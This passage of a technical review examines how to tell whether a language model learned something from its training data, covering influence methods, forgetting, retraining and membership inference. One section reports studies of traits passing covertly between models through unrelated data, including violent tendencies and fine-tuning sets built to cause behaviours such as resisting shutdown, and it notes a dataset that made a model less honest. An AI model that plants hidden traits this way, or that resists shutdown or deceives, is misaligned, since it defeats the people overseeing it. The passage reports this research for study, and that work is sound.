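The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, the word-matching method, and with Gecko, an embedding model. They measured how often each method's top ten passages included one that supported the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

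| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages from TrackStar had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

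Many of TrackStar's passages gave the model a basis for a good guess. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Neither passage states the answer, but each could help a model guess it without having read it.

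Other results look like plain errors. For the question of where Cadillac was founded, the top passage described a podcast about comics and video games. The probability test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar uses the gradients of the finished model and the test takes another training step from that same model. The test doesn't measure what a passage taught the model when it first appeared. If the model learned a common fact early in training, another training step on a passage that states it may have little effect.

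Results from small tests of influence methods can also be misleading. TRAK, an earlier method, did reasonably well at picking out supporting sentences from among 300 distractors, scoring 0.401 out of 1. Its score fell to 0.001 when Chang and colleagues used it to search 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar scored 0.365 on the larger search. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages TrackStar selected more often stated the fact in question. Finding a sentence that states a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the fact from that sentence, especially for small models.

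### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
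2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported for Live Science that violent tendencies can spread in the same way. Searching by wording or meaning would not connect a list of numbers with cats or violence.

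Preferring an animal is very different from having an ability, and the student already knew what a cat was. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could learn an ability it lacked by training on unrelated text. They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four numbers into four others. Because the network was random, its outputs could not have been in any pretraining data. A teacher model learned to predict these outputs from 50,000 examples, then wrote lists of words and answers to ordinary requests. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task's instructions, and trained the student on the rest.

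The score is R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average scores 0, and the best straight-line formula scores 0.27. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38, so the student had learned part of a complicated function without seeing any examples of it. Before training, only 3 of the student's 3,000 answers had the right format.

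This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the words alone. A student trained on the words learned the answer format but had an R² of 0. The effect was weaker with two other random networks.

Training on a teacher model's text alone improved an ability that the student model already had. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention parameters of both models. A control student, whose training data differed only in that the original model had written the answers, scored 26.6%.

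#### When it happens

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron, a model from another family, on the letter-counting teacher's answers. Its accuracy stayed near chance, though it could learn the task directly. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a wide range of subjects.

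The training method matters too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of parameters, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also mostly vanished when they fine-tuned a model with its default opening instruction and tested it without that instruction.

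*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports a trait passing from a teacher model to students whose parameters were all trained, using a stronger way of giving the teacher the trait. The conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA therefore goes too far. It remains unclear how much the effect matters in ordinary pretraining, which adjusts all the parameters on text from many sources. It is more of a concern when a developer fine-tunes a model on the outputs of another version of that model.

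#### Why it happens

One early explanation was that models link certain numbers to animal names, so making a number more likely also makes its linked animal more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted without the linked numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they traced the effect to the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer.

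*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how the student acquires a preference from such tokens. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding such a vector. The vector makes the teacher talk about cats, but it also slightly changes the numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers ends up with a similar vector, which affects its answers about animals. Another model would represent cats differently, so imitating the same numbers would not give it the same preference.

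Blank and colleagues tested this explanation's predictions. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated preference, and preferences for those animals did not pass to students. Cancelling the student's learned vector removed more than half, but not all, of the effect on its answers.

A single vector does not fully explain the abilities reported in *Beyond Owls*. Dubiński and colleagues fitted one directly to the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. When they shifted every input by a half, which put the inputs between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score dropped to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. The student had learned something more general than the vector, and how it did so is unexplained.

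#### What this means for searches

Data that transmit a trait in this way count as exposure, because the model learns from them. But someone searching the student's fine-tuning data for letter-counting exercises would find none, even though the data taught the skill. Detecting this kind of exposure requires knowing which model wrote the text and what that model had learned.

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) shows that training data can change a model's stated favourite animal even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo fine-tuned models to predict lists of uniformly random numbers, and used a simple influence estimate to work out which numbers pushed a model towards naming a chosen animal, such as an elephant, and which pushed it away. They then trained a new model on the same lists but ignored its predictions for some of the numbers,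 and its stated favourite animal changed. All the information about elephants was in the choice of which numbers to ignore. This is an extreme case of Liu and colleagues' point about n-grams, that information can reach a model through how someone selected its data. It also shows that influence estimates can pick up effects that similarity cannot. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs with the same recipe, so nobody could compile a general list of them to search for.

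In reinforcement learning, a model can receive information through scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model trained only on its own outputs acquired a hidden preference from the model that graded them. The student saw no text written by the grader, so a search of its training text would have found only its own outputs.

Reading ordinary-looking data does not reliably reveal its effects either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to build 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets that look normal but cause unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They showed 64 of these datasets to machine learning researchers, who in 63% of trials picked a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model did so in 86%. The searches favoured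 datasets with surprising effects, so people would probably do better on typical data. But Ye and colleagues also cite an accidental case, in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### How much exposure a model forgets

A search can miss data that taught the model a behaviour, because in subliminal learning the data seem unrelated to what the model learns from them. A search can also find a test item that no longer affects the model because the model has since forgotten it.

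In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data between 4 and 144 times and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on questions they had held back. They measured the length of training against the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

When models were trained for the recommended length, including a few copies of a test question in the training data raised accuracy substantially. A model with 1.6 billion parameters correctly answered 52.1% of the questions held out of its training data, 67.6% of those included four times and 95.4% of those included 144 times. The effect faded with longer training. For a model with 124 million parameters trained for 15 times the recommended length, 12 copies produced no measurable gain.

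To confirm that forgetting was the cause, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only during one early part of training. After the small model trained on clean data for another five times the recommended length, even the questions it had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. This required new data, because some of the advantage remained when the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training had a more lasting effect than copies bunched at the beginning or the end.

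The pattern also held for a larger model. The researchers trained a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on four copies of each question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued normal training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an early update that directly survives to the end is the product of

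(1 − γᵢλ)

over all the later steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 5% survives after 100,000 steps. By this calculation, the direct contribution of the first 40% of the original OLMo 7B's training had vanished by the end, as had that of the first 10% for Llama 3's largest model. An early update also affects which updates follow, so some of its influence could outlast its direct contribution. In the experiments, however, models forgot the questions faster than the formula predicts.

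Current models train for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 42 times the recommended amount for its 7-billion-parameter model. A few copies of a question early in that data probably make no difference to the model's score on that question. Bordt and colleagues suggest that in such cases, attributing a model's behaviour to individual training items makes no sense.

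These results on forgetting apply to exact copies of benchmark questions in pretraining, and forgetting may work differently for other material, such as unusual strings. Midtraining and post-training come last, so a model has little time to forget data from those stages. The ZebraLogic items in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data are therefore more worrying than the same items would be on a web page in the pretraining data.

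A model can also forget individual examples and keep the skill it learned from them. In the training run described earlier, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the data with artificial school mathematics problems, spread evenly through training. The model became much better at such problems, and slightly better even at ones that needed more steps than any it had seen. No single problem is likely to have had much effect, so measuring what a model learned from such data requires measuring the effect of the whole group of problems rather than of each document separately.

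## Removing the evidence and retraining the model

Researchers who train their own models can choose what goes into the training data, whereas searches and influence functions work with the data as it is. In counterfactual retraining, researchers train a second model on the same data with some material removed, then compare the two models. The comparison measures the effect of a whole group of texts, and it can show that a model doesn't need a kind of text that seemed essential. Researchers can also generate the data themselves, so they know what is missing without searching for it.

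### Sentences that children supposedly never hear

Long before today's language models existed, linguists were arguing about whether children could learn grammar solely from the language they hear. Noam Chomsky and many others have held that children learn rules for which they hear almost no evidence, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Their best-known example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" into a question, speakers move the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" A child who had heard only short questions, such as "Is the dog hungry?", might instead learn to move the first "is" and ask "Is the dog that in the corner is hungry?" Chomsky said that people might go through much of their lives without hearing a question that shows this rule is wrong, yet they use the right one.

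Pullum and Scholz (2002) objected in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that linguists kept repeating this claim without checking it. They listed five things that anyone making such a claim has to provide. The same requirements apply to Pichai's claim about PaLM.

| What the claim needs | Children's questions | PaLM and Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| An exact description of what the learner knows | Which "is" moves to the front | How to translate between Bengali and English |
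| A description of the sentences that would teach it | Questions like the one about the dog in the corner | Bengali sentences with English translations |
| A reason to think nobody could learn it without them | Short questions fit the wrong rule equally well | None given |
| Evidence that the learner never met them | Chomsky's assertion | Pichai's assertion, which was false |
| Evidence that the learner does know it | Experiments with children aged three to five | PaLM's answers |

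Pullum and Scholz looked for the supposedly missing questions and found some in every collection of text they tried. The 15th question in an archive of the *Wall Street Journal* was one ("How fundamental are the changes these events portend?"), as were about 1% of the first 500. Recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old named Nina included "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" Pullum and Scholz estimated that even a child in a family on welfare hears 10 million words by the age of three. If utterances average four words and 30% of them are questions, the child hears 750,000 questions, and 1% of those is 7,500 questions of the relevant kind. If that estimate were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750.

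Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied that finding some evidence does not show that there is enough. They went through all the recordings of Nina and found 14 such questions among 46,499 adult sentences, or 0.03%. They compared this with the evidence for the rule that English sentences need a subject, which children master at about the same age. Sentences that teach this rule, such as "There is a dog", made up about 1.2% of what adults said, 40 times the share of the questions. They concluded that the questions are too rare to teach children which "is" to move.

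The two sides agree more about the data than they seem to. If 0.03% of a child's 2.5 million utterances are useful questions, the child hears about 750 of them, which matches Pullum and Scholz's cautious figure. They dispute whether 750 is enough. Children may also not need these questions at all, because other sentences could teach the rule indirectly. Counting sentences can't settle either point. Researchers can train a language model without such questions, an experiment they couldn't run on a child.

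### Removing a rare English construction

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model could learn that such phrases are grammatical without seeing any. They used BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, which is about as many as a person might encounter while growing up. They searched for the right sequence of parts of speech and found 2,448 instances, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances. They deleted these, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, and trained models from scratch.

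The test used 2,027 phrases that human raters had found clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. Each came with four faulty versions, which for this example would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Misra and Mahowald scored each version C by

(1 / length of C) × log(p_model(C | preceding words) / p_frequency(C))

where p_frequency is the probability of the phrase if it depended only on how common each word is. Dividing by it prevents a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. An answer counted as correct only if the good version beat all four faulty ones.

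Models trained on the full corpus got 70% right, and those trained without the construction got 47%. Both scores are well above the 20% expected from a model that ranked the five versions at random. The paper puts chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips, but all four involve the same good phrase. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored 0%, so short word sequences don't explain these scores.

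Some instances may have survived the deletion. In a sample that Misra and Mahowald labelled by hand, the search found 17 of 18 instances. To test how much the missed instances could matter, they replaced 300 instances of the construction with a scrambled form and checked whether models learned that form from so few examples. The replacement made almost no difference. They considered 300 a safe upper limit on the number missed, but 18 examples are too few to be sure. A search with 80% recall would find at least 17 of 18 about 10% of the time, and it would leave about 600 instances in the corpus.

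In a further, more convincing control, the researchers replaced every detected instance of the construction with an order that English never uses, "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the result. These models scored 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen, and 37% on the invented order, which they had seen more than 2,000 times. Something else in ordinary English must therefore help models learn the real construction.

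To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of phrases along with the construction.

| Also removed | Example | Instances | Further drop in the score of the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after another determiner | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar words with plurals | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| All plural measures treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
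| Enough phrases to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text, as a control | | 571,874 | Small |

Removing the plural measures from the training data made the construction 36.5% less likely on average. Phrases such as "a few days" and "six months is a long time" show that English can treat several days or months as one thing, and the model apparently generalizes from them to "a beautiful five days". Removing these related phrases mattered much less when the construction itself remained in the data.

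The researchers also split the construction's instances into two halves of 1,224, one with varied wording and one with repetitive wording. Models generally learned more from the varied half. This is another reason the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model could have learned from them.

The data lacked examples of the construction but contained plenty of other evidence for it. Someone searching the data would have concluded, almost correctly, that the construction was absent. Only retraining could show which other phrases the models had learned it from.

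### Removing translations from PaLM's data

Briakou and colleagues counted the translations in PaLM's data and tested what the translations contributed. Their language-labelling program found that 1.4% of the passages mixed English with another language. The researchers read 100 of the passages that mixed English and French. Only 20 contained translations in the ordinary sense, and another 20 had loosely related content in the two languages. In 55, the text in the two languages was unrelated or appeared together for some other reason, such as a foreign title in a bibliography. The remaining five were errors. The researchers' sentence-pairing program found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of all passages.

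To check that the pairs were real translations, the researchers trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1. The pairs were therefore almost as good for teaching translation as the standard dataset, even though nobody had selected them for that purpose.

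They then trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens each. They first replaced the passages containing translations with other mixed-language passages, then replaced all mixed-language passages with text in single languages, and finally used only English. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with either no examples or five in the prompt.

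| Training data | 1 billion, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No mixed-language passages | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | – | 17.3 | – |

(The paper lists the English-only models with exactly the same five-example scores as the row above, for every group of languages and both model sizes. This looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

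Translations made up 0.5% of the training examples. When they were removed, the smaller model's score fell by more than half when it was given no examples in the prompt. The larger model's score fell by 1.8 points with no examples and by 3.0 with five. The larger model may have been better at learning from weaker evidence, such as similar words in related languages.

The filters also missed some text. The larger model still scored 17.3 after training on supposedly English text, and it could translate only from languages written in the Latin script. Briakou and colleagues suggest that the language labels missed some foreign text, or that the model used similarities between the languages. They say they aimed to remove most, but not all, of each kind of text.

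The experiment doesn't settle whether PaLM could have translated Bengali without the 43,046 pairs. Bengali belongs to a group of languages that even the 8-billion-parameter model could barely translate. With five examples, it averaged 6.6 on the group when the translations were in its training data and 5.0 when they weren't. The full PaLM is far larger, and the translations seem to matter less as models grow, so Pichai might be right that PaLM could manage without them, even though his statement about the data was wrong.

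### Corpora that follow known rules

Researchers who generate a corpus from rules don't have to search it. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues invented a language with a simple grammar, 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. A sentence may combine a thing only with properties of its own class, so a telephone can't walk. The training sentences link each thing to only about 15% of the properties in its class.

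The model first learned the grammar, after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. It took much longer to learn which descriptions fit which things. Lubana and colleagues calculated that a model relying on memory alone could get at most 20% of these combinations right. Their model reached 30% to 35%, so it must have accepted some combinations it had never seen. The limit is an estimate, and a more direct test would score only the combinations withheld from the data.

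For example, suppose the training data include "a man walks", "a man is stoic" and "a lawyer walks", but not "a lawyer is stoic". "Lawyer" is still connected to "stoic" through "walks" and "man". Nothing connects "lawyer" to "rings", which occurs only with "telephone". The model can therefore infer that "lawyer" can be combined with "stoic" but not with "rings".

Percolation theory, the mathematics of how links join into large networks, predicts roughly when such inferences become possible. In a class with E things and K properties, most of the network stays in small fragments until the data contain about √(E × K) links. With 90 things and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible combinations. Beyond that point, one large network forms, and the model can in principle infer many combinations that are absent from the data.

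The same model also improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences, shortly after it learned the rules of the language. Unscrambling exercises had been in the data from the start, so the improvement happened without any change in exposure.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, the model might acquire an ability without reading a single solution. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. They often measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

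1 − (1 − p)^k

Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1, the rate at which a model solves problems in a single attempt. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that the original models often catch up when they get many attempts, which suggests that training only made existing abilities more reliable. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, taught models individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning.

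Researchers can't confirm that a capability was absent from an ordinary model's pretraining data, because nobody knows everything the data covered. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated 30 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems and kept the data for each training stage separate. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems that need two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded a solution only when every step was right.

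On problems of the same length as in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems it also raised pass@128, by up to 42 percentage points, when the practice problems were slightly harder (11 to 14 operations) than those in pretraining. These models learned to solve problems longer than any in their pretraining data, but they had already practised each operation.

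Zhang and colleagues also varied how much pretraining covered a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. All the pretraining problems in that setting needed only two operations. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. In a run of 10 billion tokens, 1% is 100 million tokens. The threshold may be quite different for larger models and ordinary text.

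*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a skill to chains of three to five parts if the earlier instruction examples included chains of two. If those examples included no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Qu's explanation is that the model must sometimes produce a complete solution by chance, because otherwise there is no success to reward. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a thousand attempts have only a 1% chance of including a success. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every part reliably but learned nothing until they were given a modest number of worked combinations.

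Missing skills are also hard to restore. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) left four basic skills out of the instruction examples. Models could regain them later only by practising problems that combined them with other skills, not by practising them alone.

These experiments show that a model can learn to solve problems for which its data contained no worked solution, by building on easier problems. None of them shows emergence without exposure, because practice problems and rewards are training data, and a reward indicates which of the model's attempts was right.

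### Text from before a given year

Another way to exclude a subject is to train only on text written before the subject existed. In 2025, Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues at the University of Zurich and elsewhere presented Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters trained on historical text. Each model has a different cutoff, from 1913 to 1946. The model with the 1913 cutoff should contain no information about the First World War. The researchers can exclude texts about the war without having to recognise them, as long as the texts are dated correctly.

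However, dates are often wrong. A library may list a scanned novel under the year of its first edition even though the scan includes an introduction from 1990. A web page can keep its original date through years of revisions, and an archived newspaper article may include modern headlines from the surrounding page. Later facts and ways of thinking can also enter during post-training, if a current model writes the instruction examples that teach a historical model to hold a conversation.

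Researchers can check for leaks by asking the model about later events, or by searching the corpus for words that did not yet exist. These checks work best for famous events and distinctive words, so they might miss a modern footnote that explains an old idea more clearly but contains neither.

Even correctly dated text can contain earlier work that led to the discovery being tested. Text from before 1914 can't contain Einstein's finished general theory of relativity, which dates from 1915, but it can contain the outline that he and Marcel Grossmann published in 1913. It would be remarkable if a model trained on such text arrived at the finished theory, but the outline would have helped it a lot.

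### Leaving out hazardous subjects

Some developers want a model to lack an ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone create a biological threat, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a trained classifier to choose which of those to remove. The models did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

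The researchers checked for absence partly by training the filtered models on the subject that had been removed. When developers train a finished model to refuse questions or suppress what it knows, a little further training often restores the knowledge. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. This is good evidence that the filter removed most of the relevant material, because a model that still had the knowledge should have recovered it quickly.

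The test doesn't show that every relevant document was removed, since a few stray pages in a large corpus might teach a model too little for the test to detect. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. They had learned general biology and how to read technical text, so they mainly lacked particular facts rather than the ability to use them.

### Costs and blind spots

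Retraining is expensive. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so repeating the main pretraining stage of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

An H100 chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 172,000 hours for one run. At $2 to $3 per hour, that would cost roughly $340,000 to $520,000, four to five times the earlier estimate for embedding the whole corpus. Testing each new guess about where an ability came from requires another run, and several runs are better than one because results vary by chance. Misra and Mahowald trained three models for every version of their corpus.

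Researchers therefore mostly work with small models, which may need evidence that larger models don't need, as the PaLM experiments suggest. Small models also lack many of the abilities that people call emergent, so researchers can't use them to test where those abilities come from.

Removing text from an existing corpus also requires finding it, so any text the search misses stays in the retraining data. When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies of memorised passages, the retrained model could still reproduce many of them because near-copies remained. If an ability disappears after a removal, and removing the same amount of random text has no such effect, the removed text contributed to the ability. If the ability remains, the model may not have needed that text, or the filter may have missed some of it. Generated corpora avoid this problem, but they are so much simpler than ordinary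 language that it is hard to know which results also apply to models trained on ordinary text.

### Following a model through training

Retraining compares finished models, but Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that researchers should pay more attention to how models change during training. They think most researchers ask why a model gave a certain output, when it would be more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour at all. They want theories that predict a model's properties before training ends. Developers can already predict a model's average error in predicting text fairly well, but they are much less able to predict particular abilities.

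Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes findings from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In one study, small models first predicted words mainly by how common they are. Their predictions then came to resemble those of simple models that look at the previous word, the previous two words, and so on up to four. Trott and a colleague also studied when models learn to tell apart the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Models began to do this after about 2 billion tokens. At the same time, certain attention components started linking the two words in each phrase. Disabling those components made the models worse at the task, but only at checkpoints where they had already learned it.

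Checkpoints can narrow a search of the training data, because an ability that a model already has can't come from text it hasn't been trained on yet. Whatever first taught those models to distinguish the two kinds of lamb must lie in roughly their first 2 billion tokens. Narrowing the search this way also requires a record of the order of the training data. The developers of the PolyPythia models trained several copies on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting parameters. If an ability appears at the same point in every copy, the data are a more likely explanation than luck.

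Biderman and colleagues also point out that asking which data caused a behaviour can mean two things. The first is asking what would usually happen if researchers shuffled the data and retrained without certain texts. The second is asking how those texts affected the training run that produced a particular model. The answers can differ because text that comes late in training tends to have more influence. Counterfactual retraining mostly answers the first question, while a claim that PaLM taught itself Bengali is about the second.

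## Testing for exposure without the training data

The methods described so far need either a model's training data or the means to train another model. Outsiders rarely have either for a leading model. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the developers of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed the training data. Without the data, researchers can look for signs that the model has seen a text before, write tests that it can't have seen, or argue that there are too many possible test items for any training data to cover.

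### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data from how the model responds to it. Training on a text makes the model better at predicting it, so an unusually good prediction is a possible sign of membership. For a text x made of T tokens, the simplest score is the model's average loss:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A text's loss is the average of −ln p over all its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. The tester chooses a threshold and classes any text with a lower loss as a member of the training data.

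A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, so other scores are meant to correct for difficulty. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with the standard zlib library, because predictable text tends to compress well. Another subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. A third, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. All of these scores require the model's token probabilities, which the developer of a closed model may not provide.

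Researchers evaluate the scores on models whose training data is public, so they know which texts are members. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five membership scores on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. No score reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, the largest model's loss gave an AUC of 0.516. One reason for the low AUCs is that these models were trained on a huge amount of text roughly once, so a single document leaves little trace. Another is that held-out documents resemble the training documents. The average held-out Wikipedia article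 still shared over 30% of its 7-grams with the training data.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but their non-members were newer than their members. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as non-members, the AUC of the loss score rose from 0.516 to 0.680, and that of the score that uses a second model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and scoring methods were unchanged, but the newer articles were less like the training data, so the scores largely reflected when the articles were written.

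A more compute-intensive method does only somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of documents, so about half of the models were trained on any given text. To test a text, they compared the target model's loss with the losses of 128 other models, some trained on the text and some not. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553. Repetition made training texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million parameters, two passes through half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Few outsiders could afford to do this for a leading model, since they would have to train many similar models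 on similar data.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods on OLMo 2 models. They matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on wording and, where possible, on quality and date. To check the matching, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their words alone, and it did no better than chance. The best methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Among those that need no labelled examples, the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest methods, did best. On pretraining text, the average AUC across methods was 0.55.

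Shi and colleagues then repeated the test without matching the two groups, and the AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the loss-based score rose by 0.29 while that of the zlib score fell by 0.31. A tester who doesn't know how the two groups differ therefore can't tell whether a result is too high or too low.

These AUCs determine how strongly a verdict of "not a member" supports absence. The figures here assume that the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and that the tester sets the threshold so that both kinds of error are equally common. With an AUC of 0.68, the test is right 63% of the time, so the verdict multiplies the odds of absence by 0.63/0.37, or 1.7. With an AUC of 0.55, it multiplies them by 1.15. A search of the training data with 90% recall would multiply them by ten if it found nothing.

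One exception is GSM8K problems in OLMo 2's midtraining data, for which the more effective methods had an average AUC of 0.88. The zlib score's AUC reached 0.99 with the largest OLMo 2 model and 1.00 with the largest Olmo 3 model. Shi and colleagues found that purpose-built mathematics datasets are generally easier to detect than other text, including mathematics from web forums, and that the number of copies doesn't explain the difference. GSM8K problems also appear in OLMo 2's post-training data, which may contribute to the high AUCs. Membership inference can evidently work for some benchmarks, but the tester needs similar items that the model has certainly not seen, to know which scores to expect from unseen items.

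### Why membership tests miss equivalents

Membership scores depend on exact wording, so they are poorly suited to finding semantic duplicates. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. They set the threshold so that the loss score would wrongly flag 10% of unseen texts as training data. At that threshold, it flagged only 2.5% of the altered scientific papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. It probably flagged altered texts less often than unseen ones because the substituted words fitted less naturally than the originals.

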